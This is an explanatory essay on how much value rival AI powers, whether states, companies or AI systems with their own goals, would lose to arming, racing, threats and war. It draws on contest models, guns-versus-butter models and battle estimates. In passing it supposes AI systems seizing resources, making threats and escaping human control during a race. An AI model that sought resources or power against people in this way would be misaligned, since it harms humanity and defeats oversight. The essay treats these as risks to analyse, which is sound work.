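# How much value competing AI powers would lose to conflict

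## What the question asks and the terms it needs

When two powers want the same resource, they can use up a good part of what they own in deciding who gets it. Economists call the study of such losses the economics of conflict. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace it to 1954, when the economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing goods and taking them from others. Few economists built on his work until around 1990. Political scientists have separately studied why states go to war when both sides lose so much.

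Advanced AI adds a new case to this subject. Suppose two powers with about equally capable AI want the same resource, such as the land and energy for a huge data center or the metal in the asteroids. A power may be a state, a company, or an AI system with its own goals. The two might fight, build up weapons and then divide the resource without fighting, or race to claim it first. The question is how much of the resource would remain once they had settled who gets it, and what else they would have given up in the process.

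The United States and China are the closest to such a pair today. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a belief has taken hold in the United States that the two countries are already racing to build AI that matches or beats people at most mental work. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

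### One power or several

A multipolar world is one in which several AI systems or AI-backed actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Scholars of international relations often reserve the word for three or more centres of power and call a world with two bipolar. The polarity entry at the EA Forum (2021), a website of the effective altruism movement, also gives a looser sense that covers any world with more than one centre of power. The looser sense is more useful here because two rivals are enough to produce every kind of loss at issue.

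A singleton is a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) says it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allotment of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everybody follows because doing so benefits them, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or a machine. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's first examples of these are arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war, and a race to colonise space.

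The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that most discussion of advanced AI has assumed that one system, a singleton, ends up in control of everything. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* starts instead from today's multipolar world, where several rivals hold weapons that could destroy civilisation, and the others might attack first if one seemed about to take over. On that view, value could also be lost to conflict on the way to a singleton.

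How much rival AIs would lose to conflict affects whether people should prefer a world with one dominant AI or a multipolar world with many. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a one in ten chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will take humanity's side, and people may find allies among the rest. They tentatively conclude that the multipolar outcome is safer. But they add that long, fruitless warfare among the AIs could make humanity a civilian casualty, and they do not estimate how likely such warfare would be, although much of their case depends on it.

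The value lost to rivalry is the difference between what the rivals achieve and what they would achieve if they shared the same resource without arms, haste or fighting. This is a cleaner baseline than a singleton, which can lose value in other ways. A singleton may use a lot of its resources on bureaucracy, as Bostrom points out, and if it turns out bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with no neighbour to invade it or set a better example.

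### Contests and conflict

A contest is a game in which each rival spends resources it won't get back to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize. A lawsuit is a contest in this sense, but an ordinary auction is not, because the losing bidders keep their money. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, the rivals spend on arms, which can serve as a deterrent or a bargaining tool even if nobody fires them.

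To predict how much rivals will spend, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each rival, such that none could do better by changing only its own. This outcome need not be good for any of them. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's simplest contest, two equal rivals compete for one prize. They cannot both stay unarmed in equilibrium, because either could then take almost the whole prize with a trivial quantity of arms. So both arm, and under a standard assumption about how arms turn into victories, together they spend half the prize's value on arms. Each has an even chance of winning, as it would if neither had armed, so both would have been better off splitting the prize equally without arming.

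"Conflict" needs a wider meaning than war to include cases like the armed stand-off above. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' aims neither coincide nor wholly oppose each other. An outcome is off the Pareto frontier when some party could do better without making any other party worse off. This definition covers the stand-off, as well as wars, legal disputes, an overfished lake and a race to the bottom on legislation.

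Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that other people use the word more narrowly. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, define "costly conflict" more strictly, as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some alternative. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.) The two definitions cover the same cases when the rivals can share out whatever they save.

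Neither definition depends on how fairly the resource is divided. If one power takes nine tenths of it and the other yields without a struggle, the division may be unfair, but no value is lost to conflict.

### Four ways to lose value

Arming is any use of resources to take from rivals or to resist them, whether or not fighting follows. An AI power might arm by fortifying data centres or by using computing time to probe a rival's software for weaknesses. Even if these measures work, the value that the same resources would otherwise have produced is lost.

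War adds destruction to the losses from arming. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguishes the resources spent on weapons instead of civilian goods from the deaths and wrecked infrastructure of the war itself. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) describes the stakes as a pie that shrinks once fighting starts. Arming and destruction need not rise together, since two powers can arm heavily for decades and never fight, or fight before either has armed much.

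Racing loses value because it gives each side a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise take. It also involves spending, which overlaps with arming. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the model, each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, slows the growth of capability. A side that pauses for alignment loses ground immediately, while the danger from a misaligned AI comes later, so both sides cut alignment work to the minimum they can tolerate.

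Both rivals could end up without the prize. Rendall and colleagues warn that in an AI arms race humanity could lose control of AI altogether. Every asteroid might survive, but nobody who took part in the race would have any say over how it was used. A risk like this counts towards the loss even if the disaster never comes. If haste raises the chance of losing everything by ten percentage points, the expected loss from that haste is a tenth of everything.

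Threats do their damage when someone carries them out. A successful threat moves resources from one party to another and may destroy nothing, but when a threat fails, the threatener must either back down or do the harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) treats carrying out threats, whether in extortion or in an escalating quarrel, as a source of worst-case outcomes. These outcomes can be so bad because a threatener picks the harm its victim minds most, whereas a war destroys whatever is in the way. An act that uses hardly any resources can therefore destroy more value for the victim than the whole prize was worth.

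### A share of what?

Economists use the word dissipation for the share of a stated total that a struggle uses up or destroys:

dissipation = (resources used up + resources destroyed) ÷ total

The share of value lost to conflict is meaningful only if the total is stated. Suppose the world's present wealth is 100 units and two powers own half each, so that each rival's resources are R = 50. They compete for a prize worth V = 4. If they behave as in the simple contest above, they spend 2 units between them. That is half of the prize, 2% of present wealth, and, if the resources that they and their successors could one day reach come to a million units, 0.0002% of those resources.

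All three figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The first is for deciding whether the prize was worth competing for, the second measures the drop in what people could consume today, and the third is for someone who cares mainly about the very long run. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether rivalry among AI powers would be ruinous or trivial could come from people having different totals in mind.

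Now suppose the prize is the whole million units. The two powers cannot spend half of that, 500,000, because they own only 100. Even if they put everything they have into arms, they use up only 0.01% of the prize. To lose a large share of the future, they would have to wreck the prize in the fighting, lose it to an AI that neither controls, or keep competing as they grow, using the winnings from each round to fund the next. Whether a race to settle space would go that way is disputed, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay on keeping order in space, does not settle how much would be wasted.

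The share of value a power loses can also differ from the share of resources it loses. A power that simply wants as much as possible of some good may value resources in proportion to their quantity, so it loses half the value when it loses half the resources. Other powers may have wants that a modest amount mostly satisfies. If value rises with the square root of resources, a power that loses half its resources loses only about 29% of the value. A power with a project that works only on a huge scale can lose a larger share of value than of resources. If value rises with the square of resources, it loses 75% of the value when it loses half the resources.

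The size of the loss also depends on whose values are used to measure it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* distinguishes conflict that is costly "by our lights" from conflict that is costly by the AIs' own values. Usually a conflict will be both, since wars destroy things that either humans or AIs could have used. But a spiteful AI might not count a ruinous war as a loss. And if two AIs that care nothing for people destroy half of each other's resources, people may lose little, since they would have received little of those resources anyway, provided the fighting doesn't harm them directly.

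### Why rivals would pay at all

If conflict leaves everyone worse off than they could be, it is odd that anyone who thinks clearly ends up in it. The political scientist James Fearon stated this puzzle for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, and they could have avoided those losses by agreeing to the same result beforehand. Fearon shows that, under very broad conditions, there is a set of deals that both sides would prefer to war, which political scientists call the bargaining range.

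War brings losses that both sides could avoid by making a deal, even when a state expects to gain more from the war than it loses. Fearon accepts that leaders often expect this. The only exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. For Fearon, the lack of a world government to keep the peace explains why states can fight, but not why they fail to find a deal that avoids these losses.

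Arming raises the same puzzle before any fighting starts, since both rivals in the simple contest would have preferred to split the prize and buy no arms. Here the lack of an enforcer does help explain the outcome. If one side kept a promise to disarm, the other could take nearly everything with a few weapons, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that no higher authority would stop it. Rivals can therefore lose part of the prize to arming even if they never fight. The size of that loss depends on how much a lead in arms improves a side's chance of winning.

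## How much rivals spend to win a fixed prize

Economists describe the effect of arms with a contest success function, the rule that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to model groups that lobby for favours from a government. In Tullock's contest, a rival that spends xᵢ wins with probability

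pᵢ = xᵢ^m ÷ (x₁^m + x₂^m + … + x_N^m)

N is the number of rivals, and m is decisiveness, which is how strongly outspending a rival raises a side's chance of winning. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every unit of spending buys one ticket, so a side that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 67% of the time. It would win 53% of the time if m were 0.2, and 97% if m were 5.

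In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) describe one way to derive this formula. Suppose each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor follows a particular distribution, the chances of winning are exactly those in Tullock's formula, and m is high when luck matters little. So m might be high in a struggle decided by who had more computing power and low in one decided by who happened to find a breakthrough first.

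### What two equal rivals spend

Let two rivals compete for a prize worth V, which stays the same size however much they arm. (If they also had to produce what they were fighting over, arming would shrink it.) Each pays for its arms whether it wins or loses, so the first rival expects to end up with

V × x₁^m ÷ (x₁^m + x₂^m) − x₁

One more unit of arms costs the first rival one unit. The gain is V times the increase in its chance of winning, which works out as

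m × V × x₁^(m−1) × x₂^m ÷ (x₁^m + x₂^m)²

The first rival profits from more arming until this gain falls to 1. The second rival faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, x. With x in place of x₁ and x₂, the gain simplifies to mV/(4x). This equals 1 when x = mV/4, so together they spend mV/2.

A prize of 100 with m = 1 shows how the rivals get there. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* derive the best reply to any level of enemy spending, which in this case is √(100 × x₂) − x₂. If one side spends 1, the other does best to spend 9. The best reply to 9 is 21, the best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and the process settles at 25 each. There each side has an even chance at 100 and has paid 25, so it expects a net 25. Cutting its own spending to 20 would lower that to 24.4, and raising it to 30 would lower it to 24.5. If both cut to 5 at once,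 each would expect 45, but neither can get there by acting alone. (People in laboratory contests tend to spend even more than the equilibrium amount.)

### More rivals, and where the formula fails

The same steps with N equal rivals give spending of mV(N − 1)/N² each. As a share of the prize, the total is

dissipation = m(N − 1)/N

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of beating one rival with twice its spending | Share of prize spent, N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
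|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 75% | 100% | 100% on average |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% on average | 100% on average |

With more rivals, each one spends less but the total goes up. For a prize of 100 and m = 1, two rivals spend 25 each, while ten spend 9 each and have 10 left to share among them. Decisiveness matters more than the number of rivals. Going from two rivals to any larger number can at most double the loss, and the total never exceeds m times the prize. If m were 0.2, a thousand AI powers would together spend less than a fifth of the prize.

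The formula also assumes that every unit of arms costs the same. If the total cost instead rises with the square of the quantity, the effect is the same as halving m, so two rivals who would have spent 50% of the prize spend 25%.

The formula doesn't hold when m is above N/(N − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. Above that limit, it would have the rivals spend more in total than the prize is worth, which can't be an equilibrium because any of them would do better to spend nothing. Instead, they choose their spending at random so that nobody can predict it and narrowly outspend them. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) states that once m reaches the limit, rivals who all follow the same strategy expect to gain nothing. This means that on average they spend the prize's full value, which is why some entries in the table are 100%.

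Deng and colleagues consider contest designers who want as much effort as possible, such as an employer offering a bonus. These designers do well to make the contest very decisive. Anyone who regards the effort as waste therefore has a reason to prefer contests in which luck plays a large part.

### When the highest spender always wins

If m grows without limit, Tullock's contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Two equal rivals competing this way for a prize of 100 have no fixed amount they can both settle on. If both spend 50, either could spend 51 and win for certain. They could keep outbidding each other until they approached 100, where dropping out would be better. But if one drops out, the other needs to spend only a little, and then the first would gain by bidding again.

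In equilibrium, each side spends a random amount from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. A side that spends x then wins with probability x/100. Its expected payoff is 100 × x/100 − x = 0 for any x in that range, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. Each side spends 50 on average, so the average total is 100, the full value of the prize. In any single contest the total could be close to 0 or close to 200, and it exceeds the prize's value half the time. With more than two equal rivals, the average total is still 100.

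So in Tullock's family of contests, making spending more decisive never reduces the waste, but this need not be true of other contests. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) models rivals who can suppress one another. Total spending in the model rises as suppression gets stronger, peaks when the rivals start to choose at random, and then falls. Contests with the strongest suppression are therefore less wasteful than those with moderate suppression, although they are harder to predict.

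### Unequal rivals

Suppose now that one side values the prize at v₁ = 100 and the other at v₂ = 50, and that the highest spender always wins. The second side will never spend more than 50, so the first never needs to either. The first spends a random amount between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. The second stays out completely with probability 1 − v₂/v₁, which is half the time, and otherwise picks from the same range, so its average is 12.5. Expected spending is therefore

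(v₂/2) × (1 + v₂/v₁) = 25 × 1.5 = 37.5

Two equal rivals who each valued the prize at 75, the average of 100 and 50, would have spent 75.

Rivals spend less in total when they value the prize unequally. The side with less to gain cuts back or gives up because matching the other's spending isn't worth it, and the other side can then win with less. The effect is weaker where luck counts for more. In Tullock's contest with m = 1, total spending is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which is 33.3 for values of 100 and 50 and 37.5 for two values of 75.

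When the values differ, the two sides also lose value if the side that values the prize less wins it. In the all-pay auction, the side that values the prize at 50 wins a quarter of the time, which loses 50 units of value each time, or 12.5 on average, on top of the spending. The two sides end up with 50 between them, instead of the 100 they would have had if the side that valued the prize more had taken it without a contest.

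Differences in skill similarly reduce total spending. *Contest Models of War* lets one side's arms be λ times as effective as the other's. With m = 1, each side then spends λV/(1 + λ)². If the sides are equally skilled, they spend half the prize on arms between them. When λ is 4, the more skilled side wins 80% of the time and total spending falls to 32% of the prize. When λ is 9, it wins 90% of the time and total spending falls to 18%. A defender's advantage can be modelled in the same way, and it reduces spending by as much as an equal advantage for the attacker.

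Differences in wealth sometimes have no effect. With equal skill and m = 1, each side wants to spend V/4. If the poorer side can afford that, it has an even chance of winning, however rich its opponent is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with naming such results the "paradox of power".

If the poorer side's resources, R₂, are less than a quarter of the prize's value, V, it spends everything, and the richer side spends √(V × R₂) − R₂. For example, if the prize is worth 100 and the poorer side has 4, the richer side spends 16, for a total of 20, and the poorer side has a one in five chance of winning. When neither side has V/4, as with the two powers that had 100 units between them and competed for a million, both spend all they have.

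These results suggest that one strong AI power and a few weak ones would waste less on arming than the same number of equally strong powers. But the models include only losses from the struggle itself, not what the strong power might do after winning.

### When the gap in arms matters instead of the ratio

Under Tullock's formula, two tanks against one give the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000, and a side with no arms loses everything to a side with a single rifle. This is why rivals always arm in Tullock's contest, even when m is very small. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that some rivals remain at peace and some countries surrender without a fight. A country that surrenders need not lose everything, because the victor must work to find and extract the spoils.

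Hirshleifer's alternative makes the outcome depend on the difference between the two sides' arms. It uses the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

p₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k measures how sensitive the outcome is to a lead. If k is 0.04, a side 10 units ahead wins about 60% of the time, whether it has 10 units against none or 1,010 against 1,000.

With this rule, both sides staying unarmed can be an equilibrium. One more unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by k × p₁ × (1 − p₁), which is at most k/4, when the two sides are level. A unit of arms that costs 1 therefore adds at most kV/4 to a side's expected winnings. If kV is 4 or less, neither side gains by arming, whatever the other does. In Hirshleifer's example k is 0.04 and V is 100, so kV is 4, both sides stay unarmed, and each gets 50. In Tullock's contest with m = 1, the same two sides would together spend half the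 prize's value on arms.

If kV is above 4, peace between equal rivals breaks down. Whenever their spending is level, spending one more unit raises a rival's expected winnings by more than one unit. Each therefore tries to outspend the other, until spending is so high that a rival would do better to spend nothing. As in the all-pay auction, they end up choosing how much to spend at random. Hirshleifer does not work out how much they spend.

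A rival that values the prize much less than the other may spend nothing, because any attempt to catch up would cost it more than it gained. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, with k still at 0.04, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing. The second still has a 6.7% chance of winning, or gets 6.7% of the prize if they divide it.

The size of the prize also matters under the logistic rule. Rivals who leave a prize of 100 alone will arm for a prize of 200. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, two rivals with enough resources lose the same share of the prize whatever its size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) reaches a related result for contests with many entrants, where luck is added to effort and the resources used rise with the square of effort. The share of the prize spent on effort then grows in proportion to the prize. So even if AI powers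 would not arm over a single data centre, they might well arm over the asteroid belt. They would stay at peace over a prize that large only if a lead in arms had almost no effect on the outcome.

Hirshleifer expects the ratio rule to fit conflicts on an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed and fight without letting up. The difference rule suits conflicts in which the loser can hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. It isn't obvious which rule would fit AI powers better. If an AI could hide copies of itself from its rival, that would favor the difference rule. But AI systems might also be better informed than human armies, and they don't get tired, which would favor the ratio rule.

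### Estimates from real battles

The predicted loss can range from zero to the entire prize, depending on the contest success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no attempt to estimate that function from data on conflict.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, used battles from 1600 to 1973 to study what helps an army win, and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout. According to Jia and Skaperdas's (2011) review, *Technologies of Conflict*, the 2002 estimates also imply that an advantage in leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, and an advantage in morale by about 27. But Rotte and Schmidt did not estimate m.

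*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang 2009) estimates m, the exponent in Tullock's formula, from battle data, using the number of soldiers as the measure of strength for seventeenth-century Europe. The estimate is about 0.70 for 315 battles in that period and about 3.42 for 188 observations from World War II. Under Tullock's formula, two equal rivals would together spend 35% of the prize at the first value. The second is well above the limit of 2, so they would spend all of it on average. Statistical error alone doesn't explain the gap. The 95% range for the earlier wars is about 0.47 to 0.94, which implies spending 23% to 47% of the prize, while the whole range for World War II is above 2.

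Hwang also compared the ratio and difference rules, using a general formula that contains both. One of its parameters is 0 if the difference rule is right and 1 if the ratio rule is right. The estimate from the seventeenth-century battles was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which favours the ratio rule over the difference rule, the version in which peace is possible. Hwang could not repeat the test for World War II because the data give the ratio of the two sides' combat power but not the amounts.

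These figures describe how the sizes of two armies affect who wins a battle, and a war consists of many battles and much else. They don't measure the share of wealth that states waste on arms. The two estimates also measure strength differently, one by headcount and the other by combat power, so better weapons may not explain all of the rise in m.

Jia and Skaperdas point out further problems with data of this kind. Commanders send in more troops or pull them out depending on how the battle is going, so the measured strength can be an effect of the result as well as a cause of it. Morale and intelligence are hard to measure, and the historians who scored them for the main collection of battle data already knew who had won.

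Jia compared the candidate rules on results from American professional basketball and found that, unlike in war, the best fit was a rule based on the difference in effort, a close relative of Hirshleifer's. The right function may vary from one kind of contest to another, in which case we can't learn much about conflict between AI powers from musket battles or basketball. There is no record of battles between AI powers, so anyone who predicts how much they would spend on arming has to assume a value for m or k. Moving m from 0.2 to 2 raises the predicted loss for two equal rivals from a tenth of the prize to all of it.

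## How much is lost when rivals can produce or seize

A contest for a fixed prize is a good model of a fight over an asteroid, because nobody has to produce the asteroid first. But most wealth has to be produced, and resources that go into weapons can't go into production. Haavelmo modelled this choice between weapons and production, which economists call guns versus butter, and Hirshleifer took it up again in 1988.

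In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out, each of two rivals has resources R, puts x of them into arms and uses the rest for production. One unit of resources makes one unit of output. Nobody's output is safe, because everything the two rivals produce goes into one pool and the winner takes the whole pool. (They could also split it in proportion to their chances of winning, which makes no difference to rivals who don't mind risk.) With Tullock's formula for the chance of winning, the first rival expects

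[x₁^m ÷ (x₁^m + x₂^m)] × (2R − x₁ − x₂)

One more unit of arms raises the first rival's chance of winning, but it also shrinks the pool by one unit. If the rivals are equal, the gain is m/(4x) × 2(R − x). The cost is only half a unit, because each rival expects to get only half of whatever is in the pool. The gain equals the cost when

x/R = m ÷ (m + 1)

If each rival has 50 units and m is 1, each puts 25 into arms and 25 into production, and expects to get 25, half of the pool of 50. If neither had armed, each would have had 50. But, as before, neither gains by cutting its arms alone.

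Here two equal rivals spend 50% of everything they own. In the fixed-prize contest with m = 1, they also spent 50%, but only of the prize, which might have been a small part of what they owned.

The formula also works at any level of decisiveness, whereas the one for a fixed prize fails when m is above 2. Arming leaves less to fight over, so the rivals always put some resources into production. At m = 10, they would still put in 9%. If Hwang's estimates from battles applied here, two equal rivals would spend 41% of their resources on arms at the seventeenth-century value of m (0.70) and 77% at the World War II value (3.42).

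All this assumes that each side chooses its best reply to the other. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, study players who instead follow maximin, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. They prove that in some games two such players both do better than they would in any Nash equilibrium. Guns versus butter is one such game. With m = 1, the worst a rival can do is put everything into arms, and the best reply is to arm with 41% of one's own resources. Two maximin players therefore end up with 59% of their resources each, instead of the 50% they would have in the Nash equilibrium.

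### More than two rivals

With N equal rivals, one more unit of arms still takes one unit out of the pool, but the rival that buys it bears only 1/N of the loss. The gain is m(N − 1)/(N²x) × N(R − x). Setting it equal to 1/N gives

x/R = m(N − 1) ÷ [1 + m(N − 1)]

| Decisiveness (m) | Share of resources spent on arms, N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 29% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 82% |
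| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 95% |

The number of rivals matters much more here than in a contest for a fixed prize. At m = 0.2, a thousand rivals would spend less than a fifth of a fixed prize competing for it. In guns versus butter, they would spend 99.5% of their resources on arms, because each would bear only a thousandth of the output lost to its own arming. As in a fishery that nobody owns, each would have little reason to hold back.

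The world has about two hundred states but doesn't look like this, partly because states can't seize most of what other states produce.

### When rivals can seize only part of the output

Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat all output as contestable, but their model needs only one change to relax this. Suppose each rival keeps a share 1 − θ of its own output whatever happens, and only the contestable share, θ, goes into the pool. With two rivals, the first now expects

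(1 − θ)(R − x₁) + [x₁^m ÷ (x₁^m + x₂^m)] × θ(2R − x₁ − x₂)

For equal rivals, the gain from another unit of arms falls to θm(R − x)/(2x), because the pool is smaller. The cost goes up. A unit of lost output costs its owner the whole of the secure part, 1 − θ, and half of the contestable part, θ/2, which makes 1 − θ/2 altogether. The two are equal when

x/R = θm ÷ (θm + 2 − θ)

If θ is 1, this is the earlier formula, m/(m + 1). If m is 1, it simplifies to θ/2.

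| Decisiveness (m) | Share spent on arms, θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 10% |

To check one of these entries, let R be 50, m be 1 and θ be 0.1, so that each rival spends 2.5 on arms and ends up with 47.5. If one of them switched to spending 3 or 2, it would expect to end up with less. At 3, it would have 42.3 in secure output and expect 5.15 from the pool, or 47.45 in total. At 2, it would expect a total of 47.44.

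The contestable share, θ, also limits the loss. A rival can always choose not to arm at all and keep 1 − θ of what it could produce, so no equilibrium leaves it with less. When θ is 0.1, equal rivals therefore lose at most 10% of their resources to arming on average, however decisive the contest is and however many rivals there are. With m = 1 and ten rivals, the loss is 9%, compared with 90% when everything is contestable.

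The weak point of this result is that it treats security as free. In practice, owners usually have to guard what they keep, and guarding is a kind of arming too. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe contest success functions that favour a defender, and these can be applied to each side's own output. Let a unit of arms be d times as effective at guarding as at seizing, and let the same arms do both jobs. Two equal rivals then spend

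x/R = 2m ÷ (2m + 1 + d)

If d is 9 and m is 1, each side spends 17% of its resources on arms, more than three times the 5% in the table for when only a tenth of output is contestable. A side with as many arms as its rival keeps 90% of its output, but it would lose everything if it stopped arming. The low figures hold only for output that stays safe without continual defence, such as knowledge the owner can't be deprived of or goods that would be useless to a thief.

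### The paradox of power

In the basic model, a richer power neither arms more nor wins more often than a poorer rival. Suppose one power has 70 units of resources and the other 30, with m = 1 and all output contestable. Because both compete for the same pool and give up the same amount of resources for each unit of arms, each puts 25 units into arms. That is 36% of the richer power's resources and 83% of the poorer power's. Each then expects to end up with 25 units, which is 45 fewer than the richer power would have in a world without arms, but only 5 fewer for the poorer power.

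This is the strong form of Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the two sides end up equal. In a weaker form, the gap between them narrows but doesn't close. A very poor side can even end up with more than it started with. If the split is 90 to 10, the poorer side would like to put more than 10 units into arms, but it has only 10, so it puts in all of them, and the richer side puts in about 22. The poorer side then expects to end up with about 22 units, more than twice its original 10.

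High decisiveness can reverse the result. According to *The Paradox of Power*, by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, the richer side improves its relative position only when decisiveness (m) is high enough. With a 70 to 30 split, the threshold is about m = 4. The poorer side then spends everything on arms but still loses 71% of the time, so the richer side's share rises from 70% to 71%. However, the pool has shrunk to 32 units, and the richer side expects only 23 of them.

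The paradox also weakens when less output is contestable. With θ = 0.1 and m = 1, both sides still buy equal amounts of arms, 2.5 units each, but the richer side ends up with 65.5 and the poorer with 29.5. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the result depends on rivals being indifferent to risk and their products being interchangeable. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources generally has more power.

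When one power becomes more productive, its rival can gain more than it does. Suppose two powers have 50 units each, and one learns to make four units of output from each unit of resources, while its skill at making arms stays the same. It now gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it makes fewer, and its rival makes twice as many as it does. With m = 1, the productive side wins a third of the time. Its expected income rises from 25 to 42, while its rival's rises from 25 to 83, which is more than three quarters of the total gain.

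*Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) finds historical parallels in the Central Asian steppe peoples, who repeatedly conquered richer and more productive states. It also cites work by the economist Gonzalez in which a country may turn down a better technology, even for free, because owning it would be a disadvantage. But Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, since productive countries are often powerful too. In the model, an AI that was as good at designing weapons as at running factories would have the same effect as extra resources and would not put its owner at this disadvantage.

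Unlike in the fixed-prize contest, a one-sided advantage in arms doesn't reduce the total spent on them here until one side has nothing left to spend. If one side's arms are four times as effective and m is 1, that side wins two thirds of the time, but the two sides still spend half of their combined resources on arms, because the disadvantaged side makes up for its weaker arms by buying more of them.

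### When anarchy breaks down

So far the rivals have fought over output and kept their resources. If they can also capture each other's land, factories or data centres, the winner of one round is stronger in the next. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks when such rivalry can last. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A stable pattern of holdings can emerge without anyone planning it, so anarchy is not chaos. But it is fragile and can give way either to formless disorder, which he calls amorphy, or to an organised system such as a hierarchy.

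In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy can last only if the decisiveness of conflict, m, is below 1. To see why, suppose two powers always put the same fraction of their resources into arms, and after each round they hold resources in proportion to their chances of winning. One starts with twice as much as the other. If m is exactly 1, its lead doesn't change. If m is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 1.4 times, then 1.2, then 1.1. If m is 1.5, it grows to 2.8 times, then 4.8, then 10.4.

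Each rival also needs enough income to survive. In the guns-versus-butter model, when everything is contestable, each of N equal rivals ends up with R/[1 + m(N − 1)], where R is the resources each starts with and m is how decisive conflict is. If each starts with 50 units and needs 10 to survive, and m is 1, then five rivals can survive but six can't. A world of many small AI powers might therefore shrink to a few even if no single contest was very decisive.

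Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reaches the opposite conclusion for rivals that are groups instead of single actors. Each member of a group would rather leave the fighting to the others. When the model includes this problem, a mix of fighting and production remains stable even when m is above 1 and each member's income requirement is strict, although it becomes less stable as m rises.

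This could make AI powers less stable than human ones. States and armies are made up of people who would rather someone else took the risks. An AI made up of many copies with one shared goal might not have this problem, and would be closer to Hirshleifer's single actors than to Hausken's groups.

The breakdown of anarchy can also end the waste. If one rival absorbs all the others, the multipolar world becomes a singleton, with nobody left to arm against. By Hirshleifer's test, Hwang's estimate for the seventeenth century is consistent with lasting anarchy, but the estimate for World War II is not. Both estimates, however, come from single battles.

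### How AI could change attack and defence

Military technology has changed decisiveness, m, before. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years War, with its large armies and artillery, than in the days of feudal levies. AI could raise it further by reducing the role of luck. A commander who always knows where the enemy is and never misreads an order can more reliably turn a small advantage in forces into a victory. If two equal rivals could fight over all output, increasing m from 1 to 2 would raise the share of resources they devote to arming from 50% to 67%.

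Cheaper weapons don't necessarily change how much is lost. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how militaries increasingly use low-cost drones, guided by fairly simple AI models and often built from commercial parts, to destroy tanks, air defences and other systems that cost orders of magnitude more. This hurts a country like the United States, which has invested heavily in expensive platforms. But if both sides get weapons ten times as effective for the same price, the ratio of their military strength stays the same, and so does the share of resources they spend on arms.

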